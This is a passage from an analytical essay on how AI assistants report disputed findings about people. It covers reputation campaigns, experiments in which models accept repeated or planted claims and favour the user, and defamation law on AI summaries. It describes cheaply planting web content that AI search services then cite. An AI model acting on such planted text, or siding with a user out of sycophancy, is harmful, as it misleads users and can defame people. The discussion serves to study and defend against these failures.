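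The lack of a referral is weaker evidence that a conviction is sound. The commission turned down Andrew Malkinson twice before new DNA evidence cleared him in 2023, after he had spent 17 years in prison for a rape he didn't commit. Inspectors who checked 60 of its cases in 2026 found sound conclusions in all of them, but The Justice Gap reported that the number of complex cases waiting more than two years had doubled in five years. An assistant can't infer from such a delay whether a conviction is sound.

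If there is a strong sign that a finding may be wrong, the assistant should use the wording one row further down the graded list and mention the sign beside the finding. For a conviction, it should write "was convicted of" instead of "did". It should give a weak sign at most a clause. Wright's rejected appeals and new lawsuit don't qualify, because courts had already dismissed them as meritless.

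The signs change little in Gino's case. Her pending motion is about her contract, her main supporters have ties to her, and she did answer the charges. Harvard's stake in the result is already a reason to attribute the finding by writing "a Harvard committee found".

### How to report a reversal

A summary that mentions an overturned finding should open with the reversal. For Imanishi-Kari, a fair opening would be "An appeals panel cleared her in 1996 of charges that she had faked data." Thorson's experiments on corrected accusations suggest that starting with "In 1994 the government found that she had committed fraud" would leave a bad impression of her even if the next sentence corrected it.

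The assistant should also say why a finding was reversed, because people win appeals on different grounds. The Texas court declared Cook innocent. The panel in Imanishi-Kari's case decided that ORI hadn't proved its charges, which is usually the most an accused person can hope for in a fraud case. The European court decided that Navalny's trial was unfair. "Cleared", "not proved" and "unfair trial" are short enough to fit in a summary. If a retrial is still possible, the assistant should say so. It should call a reversal a technicality only if it also explains what the court decided.

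Parliament passed a law quashing most of the Post Office convictions as a group, without anyone examining each case, so an assistant needs separate wording for them. A few of the people may have stolen money, but an assistant can't know which, if any, and the law no longer treats any of them as convicted. If a user asks about a named former sub-postmaster's conviction, the assistant could write "Parliament quashed the conviction in 2024, along with hundreds of others based on faulty software." If the user only asks who runs the village shop, it shouldn't mention the conviction.

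## How people fill the record, and whether language models give way

In 2008 Jeffrey Epstein, an American financier, pleaded guilty in Florida to soliciting a minor for prostitution. He went to jail and had to register as a sex offender. A guilty plea is near the top of the graded list of findings, so any fair summary of his life would have included the plea, but from 2010 he paid people to make it hard to find.

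### Jeffrey Epstein's campaign

*Inside Jeffrey Epstein's push to cleanse his past online* (Hsu and Bensinger, 2026) described the campaign using emails and financial records that the US Justice Department released. In September 2010 Al Seckel, who presented himself as an expert on optical illusions, offered to make the bad Google results disappear. Epstein accepted within two hours. By Seckel's count, Google had more than 75 pages of damaging results for Epstein's name and nothing good.

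Seckel's team couldn't delete the news reports, so they tried to push them off the first page of search results. They built several websites about Epstein's interest in science and philanthropy and opened social media accounts for him. Writers in the Philippines reworded the text hundreds of times so that the pages wouldn't look forced. The team also promoted pages about other men called Jeffrey Epstein, including a hair transplant doctor, and invented another, with a website about sports. An AI assistant that writes a single paragraph might merge the namesakes into one person, though someone looking at a list of links can usually tell them apart.

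Flattering articles about Epstein also appeared on HuffPost and Forbes, which at the time published pieces by outside contributors. The articles left out that he was a registered sex offender. Forbes removed one in 2019 for not meeting its standards, and HuffPost says its editors didn't oversee contributors' posts.

Articles like these were useful on Wikipedia too. *Epstein's obsessions*, an article by Smallbones in Wikipedia's newspaper, quotes an email telling Epstein that good material could get into his entry only if the mainstream press printed something positive that editors could cite. An assistant that trusts a page because it has "Forbes" at the top can also be misled by such articles.

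Epstein paid one search specialist at least $22,500 and a reputation firm $12,500 for a one-month trial. Another specialist billed him nearly $51,000 in seven months. The Signpost quotes him complaining that nobody had told him about a $10,000 monthly fee.

The money bought only temporary changes to Epstein's Wikipedia article. By November 2010 Seckel had replaced the mug shot and the description of the guilty plea with a better photograph, captioned "American financier and philanthropist". But he reported that 27 editors were watching the article and reversing his team's changes, often within 15 minutes. He was asking Epstein for money at the time, so he may have exaggerated the difficulty. The damaging material did come back, and editors blocked several accounts. According to Smallbones (2020), in *I have been asked by Jeffrey Epstein*, one account had removed the conviction with the explanation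 "As a living person, this is his right."

A separate article about Epstein's foundation got much less scrutiny. An account linked to him wrote most of it, and the version Wikipedia accepted in August 2013 said the foundation funded projects worth $200 million a year. The foundation's financial statements showed less than $20 million over 18 years. The article also included a short biography of Epstein that didn't mention his conviction. An assistant searching for his philanthropy could easily have retrieved this article and missed the main one.

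Between 2012 and 2017 the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) accepted $750,000 from him. According to a report MIT later commissioned, six sentences or paragraphs in his Wikipedia article could have warned the lab's director, but the article also contained statements that "could be read as undercutting the strength of some of the allegations". So the campaign gave people who wanted the money a reason to take his conviction less seriously, though it didn't hide the conviction from MIT. It is hard to say how much difference this made, because MIT also considered the risk to its reputation and took the money anyway.

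### Promotional websites and paid Wikipedia edits

Anil Potti's campaign was cheaper and apparently didn't use false statements. Potti, a cancer researcher at Duke University, resigned in November 2010 after allegations that he had falsified his résumé and published faulty research. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Potti hires online reputation manager*, more than a dozen new websites and social media accounts carried only positive information about him. The reputation firm he hired typically charged $500 a month to influence the search results for one name, and $550 to build a website.

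Articles from The New York Times and the Chronicle still came up in searches for his name, but the new pages crowded out other coverage and the journals' retraction notices.

The statements on the sites seemed to be correct, so an assistant that checked each sentence would have found nothing wrong. But one site described Potti's interest in lung cancer patients and his work on Duke's cancer programmes without mentioning the three clinical trials that had ended because of the scandal. Jerome Kassirer, a former editor of The New England Journal of Medicine, told the Chronicle that Potti seemed to have crossed a line by not giving the whole story.

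No official body had found misconduct when the sites went up. In 2015, the Office of Research Integrity concluded that Potti had "engaged in research misconduct". Retraction Watch's *It's official* reported that he had put false data into research reports from six federal grants. Promotional pages from 2011 can't include a finding from 2015, so an assistant needs to check a page's date even if everything on it is true.

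People also publish about themselves for good reasons. KevinMD's *you won the lawsuit search still says you lost* (2026), an opinion piece for doctors, points out that a ruling in a doctor's favour may be in a court file that search engines can't read. The doctor's own page about the ruling could then be the best source a search can find. The piece argues that general praise wouldn't help, because a patient who searches for the doctor's name and "malpractice" wants to know how the case ended.

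An assistant can use the same distinction. Gino answers the findings against her on her website, so the site is relevant to a question about them. Potti's sites never mentioned his retractions, so no number of them would have been relevant to a question about his honesty.

Some clients pay for changes that hardly anyone will notice. In January 2026, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism newsletter *London PR firm rewrites Wikipedia for governments and billionaires* reported that Portland Communications had hired middlemen to edit Wikipedia for clients such as Qatar. Six former employees described the work. The edits added caveats to criticism of Qatar or put favourable material above it, and obscured mentions of a terrorist-financing case involving Qatari businessmen.

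The alleged edits date from 2016 to 2024, according to Briefly's *Prominent PR firm accused of commissioning favourable changes to Wikipedia pages*, and a firm called Web3 Consulting made many of the earlier ones. Portland and Qatar didn't respond to the Bureau, but Portland has denied having a relationship with Web3 Consulting.

Wikipedia's conflict-of-interest rule didn't prevent any of this. Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher quoted in Citizen Lab's *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026), says that small edits make a story credible because people hardly notice them. An assistant is even less likely to notice them, since it usually receives only the current text. But Wikipedia keeps every earlier version, so a developer could have the assistant check whether someone recently softened the passage about a finding.

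### Repetition

Reputation firms now also sell help with AI answers. In Search Engine Land's *Why AI search is your new reputation risk*, the head of one such firm says that the most repeated claim does better in AI answers than the most accurate one. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but researchers have found something similar.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Jakob Schuster, Vagrant Gautam and Katja Markert tested 13 models from four developers, all open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. They changed one detail at a time in descriptions of people, buildings and organisations, which gave them 7,440 pairs of conflicting descriptions. The subjects were invented, so the models' training data couldn't show which version was right.

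Each model saw the two versions as tables and answered a multiple-choice question about the detail that differed. The researchers first showed the tables without sources, then named a source for each and measured how much the answer probabilities changed. Suppose a model gives two birth dates a 50% chance each. If naming a government registry as the source of one date raises that date's chance to 60%, the model has a 10-point preference for the registry. The researchers showed every pair in both orders so that a tendency to pick the first table wouldn't affect the result.

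Overall, the models ranked government agencies highest, then newspapers, then individuals, whether named people or social media accounts. Eleven of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. That ranking would be a reasonable starting point for an assistant choosing between a court's ruling and a defendant's posts.

Repetition reversed this order. When the researchers set one table from a government agency against two identical copies of a table from one social media account, the second copy moved the answers towards the account by an average of 30.04 points, and every model preferred the repeated claim. Attributing the two copies to two different accounts moved the answers only slightly more, by 33.90 points. But when the researchers showed the table once and named both accounts on it, the answers moved by just 6.17 points and the models still preferred the government's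 table.

Two accounts supported the claim in each of the last two versions, so a model that counted sources should have treated those versions alike. Instead, the models mostly responded to repeated text. An assistant should not let repeated denials sway it in this way, because each denial after the first has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

In the prompt, the researchers told the models to assess each source's credibility and added, "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." This warning helped, but in most cases it didn't fully restore the original order.

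Further training worked better. The researchers trained Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, to keep its original answer when one table appeared twice. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the original preferences between sources. They tried it only on that model.

The experiment differs from an assistant's job. The models knew nothing about the subjects and couldn't reason before answering. They also had to pick a side, whereas an assistant can report both. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most models still picked a side most of the time. All 13 models are well behind those that leading assistants now use.

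In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) ran a related test on four models, including two commercial models from Google. They gave the models 80 false claims about invented people, presented as reports from invented news outlets, and asked whether each claim was true. The table shows the share of false claims each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three different wordings | Three copies, with a note that they share one source |
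|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

Without a report, the models accepted at most 1% of the claims. The two small models, Llama and phi4, treated copies of a report as confirmation. Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always accepted a single report, so copies could add little. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise from 64% to 76% could be chance, but the model accepted every claim that appeared in three different wordings. Any chatbot can now reword pages in seconds, which Epstein needed a crew of writers to do.

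More copies didn't always lead models to accept more claims. Llama and phi4 both accepted fewer after ten copies than after three, and the longer prompt doesn't explain the drop for phi4.

False claims were less persuasive when they concerned facts the models had learned in training. Three copies raised phi4's acceptance of such claims only from 7% to 24%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 6% to 16%. A model that learned about the Harvard findings in training would therefore probably be harder to mislead about Gino than about someone absent from its training data.

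How closely a page matches the question also matters. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026), a paper on models that answer from retrieved documents, describes earlier research in which relevance largely decided the answer and signs of credibility had little effect. The tables in *Whose Facts Win?* were all equally relevant, which may be why the source labels mattered. On the web, a page headed "Did Francesca Gino fake her data?" would have an advantage over a 1,288-page committee report, whoever wrote the page.

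### Planted web pages

In these experiments, the researchers gave the models the text directly, whereas an assistant on the live web has to find it first.

In 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published an article on his own website that ranked technology journalists by how well they ate hot dogs. He put himself first and cited a contest in South Dakota that never took place. He says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT were repeating this within 24 hours.

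Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then tried to take Germain's place with an article about a later contest in Paris, but failed. Germain thinks this was mainly because more pages repeated his claim, including a BBC article in which he said it was false. If he is right, this is bad for people who are wrongly accused, because every rebuttal they publish repeats the accusation.

Nobody else had written about hot dog contests between technology journalists, so his page had no competition. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, tested how much competition matters. In April 2026 they posted articles on public platforms where ordinary people can open accounts, then questioned ten AI search services, including ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok and Perplexity.

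Eight of the ten services cited the articles about an invented concept within a week. From the day a service first cited them, its answers cited the articles an average of 63% of the time and repeated their distinctive invented details 32% of the time. Only three services cited the articles on a topic that people were already discussing widely. Those three cited them in an average of 19% of answers and repeated such details 3.5% of the time.

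One new page probably couldn't change an answer about Gino much, because so many people have written about her. A dentist who has been the subject of one short news report is much more like the invented concept. But Liu and colleagues planted no claims about real people, so nobody knows how well their findings apply to them.

Where posts appeared mattered more than how many there were. One article on a platform that a service often cited had more effect than over 20 similar posts on platforms it rarely cited. Forty posts on the researchers' own blog got no citations in a week. Germain's site did much better, perhaps because he is an established reporter.

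This may favour people who hire professionals over people who write their own rebuttals. Liu and colleagues paid a marketing service $14 to promote an invented research topic. The service put 13 posts on five platforms within 28 minutes, and one AI search service cited one of them within an hour. The purchase cost far less than Epstein's one-month trial, but a single purchase doesn't show how often such services succeed.

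### When the user has a stake

An interested party can also give their side directly to the assistant instead of posting it online. Gino, a Data Colada author or a friend of either could include it in the message that asks for a summary.

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tested whether models favour the person asking. They wrote 60 disputes about matters such as loans, inheritance and shared flats, with a paragraph from each side. The models always saw both paragraphs and had to choose between "You" and "Them". The researchers changed only which side was the user's and the order of the paragraphs.

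Both models tested, GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, tended to favour the user. For GPT-4.1, making one party the user raised the logarithm of the odds of choosing that party by an average of 9.34, slightly more than the difference between a 1% chance and a 99% chance. GPT-4.1 favoured the other party in a minority of disputes, while Qwen favoured the user in all 60.

Instructions did not reliably correct the bias. Telling the models to ignore which side was the user's reduced the bias in GPT-4.1 but did not remove it, and had little effect on Qwen. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic, meaning not to flatter or agree with the user, made it favour the other party.

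Hiding which person was the user worked better. The researchers gave a fresh copy of the model the same two paragraphs, but replaced "my side" and "their side" with labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q". They then showed the original model the copy's choice. GPT-4.1 accepted it 79% of the time and Qwen 85%, though both accepted it more often when it favoured the user.

A developer could go further and have a separate copy of the model write the summary after seeing only the person's name and a neutral version of the question. The assistant would then give the user this summary unchanged, so the conversation couldn't influence it. The summary can still include the user's own evidence, as long as the copy isn't told who supplied it.

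Other studies also found that the way a user presents a dispute matters. In *What Did They Mean?* (2026), models went along with the narrator's account in 13 of 36 answers when the user told the story in the first person, and in 7 of 36 when the same kind of story was in the third person, though these numbers are small. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that a user's opinion swayed models, but that the user's claimed level of expertise made almost no difference. "I think Gino is innocent" may therefore influence an answer more than "I am a law professor".

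GPT-4.1 is well out of date, and current models may be much better at this. Someone would need to test them on disputes that a court or panel has already decided.

### Remedies and their gaps

The most direct remedy for repetition is to group documents by origin and show the model only one from each group. When Metales and colleagues did this in a simulated stream of news, their four models accepted 10 to 24 percentage points fewer of the copied lies. Acceptance of true claims also fell, but by at most 4.2 points.

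Grouping would help the accused as well as their critics. Metales and colleagues found that almost 19% of 200,000 news articles from 2017 to 2019 had a near-copy at another outlet. Most of the copies they examined came from news agencies, papers with the same owner or syndicated columns. If 30 newspapers print the same agency story about Gino, an assistant should treat it as one report.

The software that found those copies compares wording, so it missed all 200 articles that a model had reworded. Metales and colleagues therefore also compared names, dates and numbers, because a reworded article keeps most of these while independent reporting usually adds some. They treated the later article as a copy if less than 40% of these details were new. This method caught 91% of one model's rewrites and wrongly flagged 1 of 100 pairs of independent reports.

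It did much worse on articles that journalists had rewritten from an agency story or a press release, catching only 17% of them, because journalists usually add details of their own. Ten local papers that each rewrote the same press release from Gino's lawyers could therefore still look like ten sources.

Another remedy is to count authors instead of pages, so that Potti's dozen sites and accounts count once, but authors can be hard to identify. The Duke Chronicle connected one of Potti's sites to the reputation firm because the site's public contact details included the firm's email address. Owners can hide such details.

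Counting authors also fails when someone hires writers or invents them. The contributors who praised Epstein on Forbes and HuffPost would each have counted as a separate author. AI makes it even easier to invent authors. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of the sources that AI search services cite, refers to a NewsGuard list of 2,089 news websites that don't disclose that AI writes them.

Metales and colleagues had no defence against separate sources whose authors agree to tell the same lie, because there are no copies to remove. An assistant therefore still has to consider whether each author checked anything.

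Developers can also label each document with its source, for example "written by the accused" or "court judgment". The source preferences in *Whose Facts Win?* suggest that models respond to such labels, but they can respond too strongly. When Metales and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro that several reports came from one source, it rejected every claim, true or false, although it had accepted most claims from a single report with no note. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* similarly observes that an instruction about copies can reduce the weight a model gives to evidence that isn't a copy.

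A label on Lessig's exhibit might therefore lead an assistant to dismiss even his checkable point about the payment receipts. Labels should identify the speakers on both sides and include no instruction to distrust them. Labels can't help with a ghostwritten article, which will carry the wrong name.

The most useful remedy is to look for the finding itself, such as the judgment, the retraction notice or the entry in a licensing board's register. Potti's sites could push retraction notices down a page of search results, but they couldn't remove them from the journals. Similarly, promoting a suspended dentist on five platforms can cost $14, but it can't change the board's register.

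However, an assistant has to open the document. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) found that models often retrieved the right evidence but answered from the short extracts in the search results. Those answers were more likely to be out of date or to cite a page that didn't support the claim. Giving the relevant evidence directly to the models reduced these failures but didn't eliminate them, so a developer should also have the assistant check its finished sentence against the document.

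Some findings aren't available to read. Before Harvard's report on Gino became public, anyone who asked about her had to rely on what the two sides and the press said about it. In such a case, the assistant should name the source it is relying on, because "Harvard found" would suggest that it had read the report itself.

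## Who answers for what an AI summary says

A person who thinks an AI summary is wrong may sue the company that runs the assistant. When a search engine only listed links, the company could usually reply that somebody else had written the page. An assistant writes its own sentences, and German courts have begun to treat them as the company's statements. American websites have long relied on Section 230, a 1996 law that protects them from liability for what other people post. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?*, law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer discuss why Section 230 doesn't cover AI-generated text.

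If the company is responsible for the sentence, the wording of a finding matters legally as well as ethically. The five views lead to different wordings, and the law protects some of those wordings much better than others.

### Defamation and two protections

Defamation is a false statement about an identifiable person, made to someone else, that damages the person's reputation. Libel is the written form. In England the publisher has to prove the statement was true, while in the United States the person suing usually has to prove it was false, at least on matters of public concern. An American public figure such as Gino must also prove "actual malice", meaning the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. A private person usually needs to prove only carelessness.

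Under the repetition rule, someone who repeats an accusation is liable for it as if they had made it themselves, even if they name the source. Writing "a blogger says the dentist assaults patients" is therefore nearly as risky as writing "the dentist assaults patients". The rule has exceptions that allow people to report trials safely.

The fair report privilege is the main exception. It protects a fair and accurate account of an official proceeding, such as a trial or a judgment, even if something said there was false. The account can be short, but it mustn't make the result look worse for the person than it was. Many American courts also require the writer to make clear that they are describing a proceeding. England's Defamation Act 1996 gives similar protection, but for some reports, a publisher who refuses to print a reasonable reply loses it.

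The other protection is reportage, which covers neutral accounts of a dispute. A federal appeals court in New York established it in 1977 in *Edwards v. National Audubon Society*. An editor at the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, had written that scientists who cited bird counts to defend the pesticide DDT were paid to lie. The New York Times reported the accusation, named several scientists and printed their denials. A jury found against the newspaper, but the appeals court reversed the verdict. It held that the press may report serious charges by a responsible, prominent organisation against a public figure, even if the reporter doubts them, as long as the account is accurate and disinterested. A publisher who endorses the charges loses the protection. Many American courts have declined to adopt the rule.

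Section 4 of the UK's Defamation Act 2013 protects a statement on a matter of public interest if the publisher reasonably believed that publishing it was in the public interest. A publisher who checked nothing would normally struggle to show this. But the judge must disregard the failure to check if the statement was part of an accurate and impartial account of a dispute involving the person suing.

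An AI company may find section 4 hard to rely on, because it depends on what the publisher believed and no employee reads an answer before the user does. The company could perhaps point to its general rules for answers about disputed findings, if it has any.

### How the five summaries would fare

A summary that follows the formal findings has the best protection. "A federal judge rejected her remaining claims" is a plain report of a ruling. Harvard's findings are less straightforward because Harvard is a private university and its committees aren't official bodies in the usual sense. But Harvard filed the first committee's report in court and a judge released it, so an assistant can describe it as part of the court record. If the assistant writes "Gino committed research misconduct" in its own voice, the company probably loses the privilege and would have to rely on the statement being true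 or on Gino being unable to prove malice.

A summary that follows newspaper coverage also includes the blog's accusations, and a blog post isn't an official proceeding. The reportage defence might cover them if a court considered Data Colada responsible and prominent enough. Under the *Edwards* rule, that defence protects only charges against public figures, so it wouldn't cover a blog's accusations against an ordinary dentist. If fifty newspapers printed the same accusation, that would help show that the company wasn't careless, but it wouldn't make the accusation true.

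The right of reply fits the reportage defence best, since a summary that gives the accusation and the answer is close to what section 4 describes. The defence fails if the answer accuses a third person. If an AI repeated a claim that a named research assistant had altered Gino's data, the rule about impartial accounts wouldn't excuse the company for not checking, because the research assistant isn't a party to the dispute between Gino and Harvard.

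Leaving out an old conviction can't defame the person who has it. English law gives publishers a reason to leave out spent convictions, because under the Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974 someone who maliciously publishes one can't use its truth as a defence. An answer that includes a conviction but omits the successful appeal is more dangerous, because it is neither fair nor accurate.

An assistant takes the greatest risk when it weighs the evidence itself, because "she probably did it" is then its own finding and not a report of someone else's. American and English law both protect opinions, especially when readers can see the facts behind them, but it isn't clear that an AI's opinions will get the same protection. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* argues that AI output deserves as much First Amendment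 protection as The New York Times. But in 2026 a Munich court reasoned that an algorithm's opinion isn't anyone's personal conviction, so a company that publishes one is mainly doing business and only secondarily exercising free speech. This is another argument for giving users reasons they can check instead of a verdict.

### The Munich injunction

The Munich case concerned two related publishers of books and magazines. In January 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam" to the name of their online shop. Anyone who accepted the suggestion saw an AI Overview, the summary that Google puts above its search results. The overview began with "Yes" and accused the publishers of luring customers into subscriptions. The AI had apparently mixed them up with other companies. One source it cited, a law firm's warning, didn't mention them.

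The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't handle complaints sent to that address and referred the lawyers to an online form. They filled it in, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

In May the regional court, LG München I (2026), granted an interim injunction, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The judges treated the overview as Google's own statement because it organised the material in its own way, gave advice and made claims that none of the linked pages contained. They rejected the argument that users could check the links. A newspaper is responsible for a false headline even if the article corrects it, and they thought the same should apply to a summary that readers can understand on its own. They also noted that the feature would be much less useful if users had to check every link.

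The way the court divided the burden of proof could matter for disputed findings. Google had to show that the most damaging factual claims were true, and anonymous customer reviews weren't enough. The judges considered the claim that the publishers worked with a debt collector much less damaging, and the publishers had to show that it was false. They hadn't, so they lost on that point.

If a German court applied this approach to "Gino falsified data", the AI company would need evidence about the spreadsheets. For "a Harvard committee found that she had committed misconduct", it could produce the committee's report. The report might not be enough, though, because German courts let the press report an unproven suspicion only under certain conditions. For example, the reporter must normally ask the person for comment first, which an assistant can't do.

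The ruling isn't final. Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling* (2026) reported in June that Google would appeal and that the company described the errors as specific and narrow. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, lists decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm that reach similar conclusions under different laws. The Hamm case can go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, whose decision would carry more weight than any of these rulings.

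A Berlin court reached a different result four days after Munich. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), a law firm's comparison, explains that a perfume maker had sued because AI Overviews named cheaper imitations of its scents. The court saw the overviews as a search format, partly because each statement linked to a matching result. This was a trademark case, so it settles nothing about defamation, but it suggests that an assistant is safer staying close to its sources than adding its own conclusions.

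### The American cases

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint, and it invented an accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial. The journalist had seen ChatGPT make things up before and had agreed to terms that warned about errors, and ChatGPT had replied that it couldn't do what he asked. The judge decided that a reasonable reader in that position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact. Walters also had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the answer would probably be false. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026) described early results as favouring developers, but two later rulings went against Google.

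Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist, alleges that Google's AI tools invented sexual assault accusations and a criminal record for him. He had complained publicly in 2023 and 2024, and Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. All 22 statements in his lawsuit date from after those letters. On 24 July, Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the case, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, so the two sides can now demand evidence from each other.

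This was an easy test for Starbuck to pass, because at this stage a Delaware judge asks only whether the plaintiff could possibly win. Adams even accepted for the moment a figure from Google's AI, that 2,843,917 people had received false statements about Starbuck. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe a machine he accused of constant lying. Google doesn't contend that the 22 statements are true. For this motion, it also assumed that AI output can be defamatory, so the judge didn't have to decide whether it can.

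The letters could matter most later, because Starbuck is a public figure and will need clear and convincing evidence that the people responsible at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly ignored that possibility. Adams thought it possible that they had learned from the letters that the statements were false and had done nothing.

James Keene, whose prison memoir became the television series *Black Bird*, pleaded guilty in 1997 to conspiracy to distribute drugs and received a ten-year sentence. He then helped the FBI gather evidence against a suspected serial killer in return for a pardon, and his conviction was later expunged. According to his complaint, Google's AI Overviews described him in May and June 2025 as serving life without parole, in one case for murdering three women. They cited a Wikipedia page that contained neither claim.

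Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) quotes at length from the ruling of 14 September, in which Judge Thomas Durkin of the federal court in Illinois let most of the case proceed. Google relied on *Walters*, but Durkin thought someone who searches for "Jimmy Keene net worth" is looking for facts and has no particular reason to doubt the answer. The link to an accurate page did not help Google either. Durkin reasoned that a citation makes readers think the summary reflects its source, so they see no need to look at the source itself. The Pew browsing data suggest he is right about how readers behave.

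Durkin didn't decide whether a disclaimer would have changed the result, because the two sides disagree about whether users saw one. Adams left the same question open. A developer can't yet rely on "AI may make mistakes" as a defence, though *Walters* shows that repeated, specific warnings to an experienced user can work.

### Invented facts and distorted findings

Nearly all these cases concern things that never happened. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) describes another example, in which Google's AI named a newspaper's illustrator as the alleged murderer in the story they had illustrated. None of these people had a finding against them to dispute. The rulings therefore don't establish what happens when an assistant accurately reports that Harvard found misconduct and that Gino says Harvard was wrong.

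Keene's case comes a little closer. One of the four overviews stated only that he "was convicted of drug trafficking", and the legal claim over it did not go forward. His amended complaint, filed on 14 October, left out the exhibit that the court had dismissed. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), the new complaint quotes newer overviews that called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a "former drug-dealing kingpin". Keene says he never sold guns and was never a kingpin. These descriptions exaggerate a real conviction, which makes them harder to spot as false than an invented life sentence. Google hadn't responded by mid-October.

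The closest cases are two lawsuits by Sergii Grybniak, whom the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused of selling crypto tokens without registering them and of misleading investors. A federal judge found that he had broken the registration rules, but that the facts on the fraud charges were still in dispute. Grybniak then settled without admitting or denying the SEC's allegations, and paid a $100,000 penalty.

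The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) reports that a man has sued Google and X over answers stating that a federal court had held him responsible for deception and securities fraud. The SEC had accused him of fraud, but no court had found that he committed it. By Volokh's count, these were the eighth and ninth American lawsuits of their kind. Volokh pointed out that newspapers often face claims that they overstated what a document said.

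Grybniak's complaint concerns the difference between rows of the graded list. The assistant should have written something like "A court found that he sold unregistered securities. The SEC also accused him of fraud, and he settled without admitting it." The fair report privilege would probably protect those sentences, because they match the record. It is unlikely to protect an answer that presented an accusation as a ruling. A summary of Gino's case would make the same mistake if it said that Judge Joun had confirmed the misconduct.

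### Data protection complaints

The person can also use European data protection law, without having to prove malice or damage to their reputation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data accurate and lets people ask for corrections. It protects only human beings, so the Munich publishers couldn't use it.

In March 2025 noyb, a privacy campaign group in Vienna, complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of a man who had asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT had replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder a third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children, but he had no criminal record. noyb argued that a general warning about mistakes doesn't satisfy a legal duty to be accurate. It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false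 output and adjust the model, and to fine the company.

By the time noyb filed the complaint, ChatGPT had begun searching the web for people's names and had stopped calling the man a murderer. noyb objected that the false claim might still be in the model. Web search had apparently fixed the answer without anyone correcting what the model learned in training. That is good enough for a user who gets the new answer, but it may not protect the man if the search fails.

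An earlier noyb complaint, filed in Austria in 2024, concerned a public figure's date of birth. According to noyb, OpenAI told him it couldn't correct the date, and couldn't block it without blocking everything else about him. The same all-or-nothing choice led to ChatGPT's list of banned names.

Both complaints were about errors. Someone who disputes a sound finding would have a weaker case, since "a committee found" is accurate data about what the committee did. But Article 18 of the GDPR could help them. A person who contests the accuracy of data can ask a company to restrict use of the data while it checks, with exceptions that include important public interests. If a company accepted every such request without scrutiny, a determined person could keep a finding out of its answers for long periods by repeatedly sending new requests.

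### Notice and correction

A company can't know in advance every false sentence its model will write, but it can know about one after somebody reports it. Volokh has proposed basing liability on such reports, because a company that learns of a specific false statement and doesn't take reasonable steps to stop it would then be publishing it knowingly. The Volokh Conspiracy suggested in October 2025, writing about Starbuck's lawsuit, that continuing to publish the falsehoods after Google's staff and lawyers knew of them might be enough for actual malice.

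LG München I considered a similar rule. The judges were willing to suppose that Google's duty to check begins only with a complaint. Courts limit that duty to obvious errors for ordinary search results, but the judges would not do so for AI summaries, because Google can compare its summary with the pages behind it without contacting anyone. If the duty were limited that way, they reasoned, people would have no remedy for errors that take some work to confirm, because they couldn't sue websites that had never made the claim.

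Notice works well for invented facts. Anyone at Google could have opened the Wikipedia page and seen that it didn't mention a life sentence. Notice works much less well if the person's real complaint is about the finding.

Suppose Craig Wright wrote to every AI company that he was Satoshi, that Mellor's judgment was wrong, and that any further mention of forgery would be malicious. A company that kept its answer would probably win in court, but it would have to pay lawyers, and Wright has a history of suing. Deleting the mention of forgery would be cheaper, and no user could sue for defamation over the omission of a true finding, so all the legal pressure favours deletion. People with lawyers would then have an easier way to remove a finding than Epstein had, because they would not need to build websites.

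The law favours the company here, at least in the United States. In *Edwards*, the appeals court wrote that actual malice could not rest on "mere denials, however vehement", because people so commonly deny accusations against them. This is nearly the same argument as the one for giving a repeated denial a likelihood ratio of about 1. A letter containing only a denial gives the company no new reason to doubt the finding, but a letter enclosing a judgment that quashes the conviction does.

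A complaints team could therefore begin by asking whether the person disputes the summary or the finding.

| The person writes | What the company should check | What it should do if the check supports them |
|---|---|---|
| "I never received a life sentence" | Whether any source reports one | Remove the claim and test similar questions |
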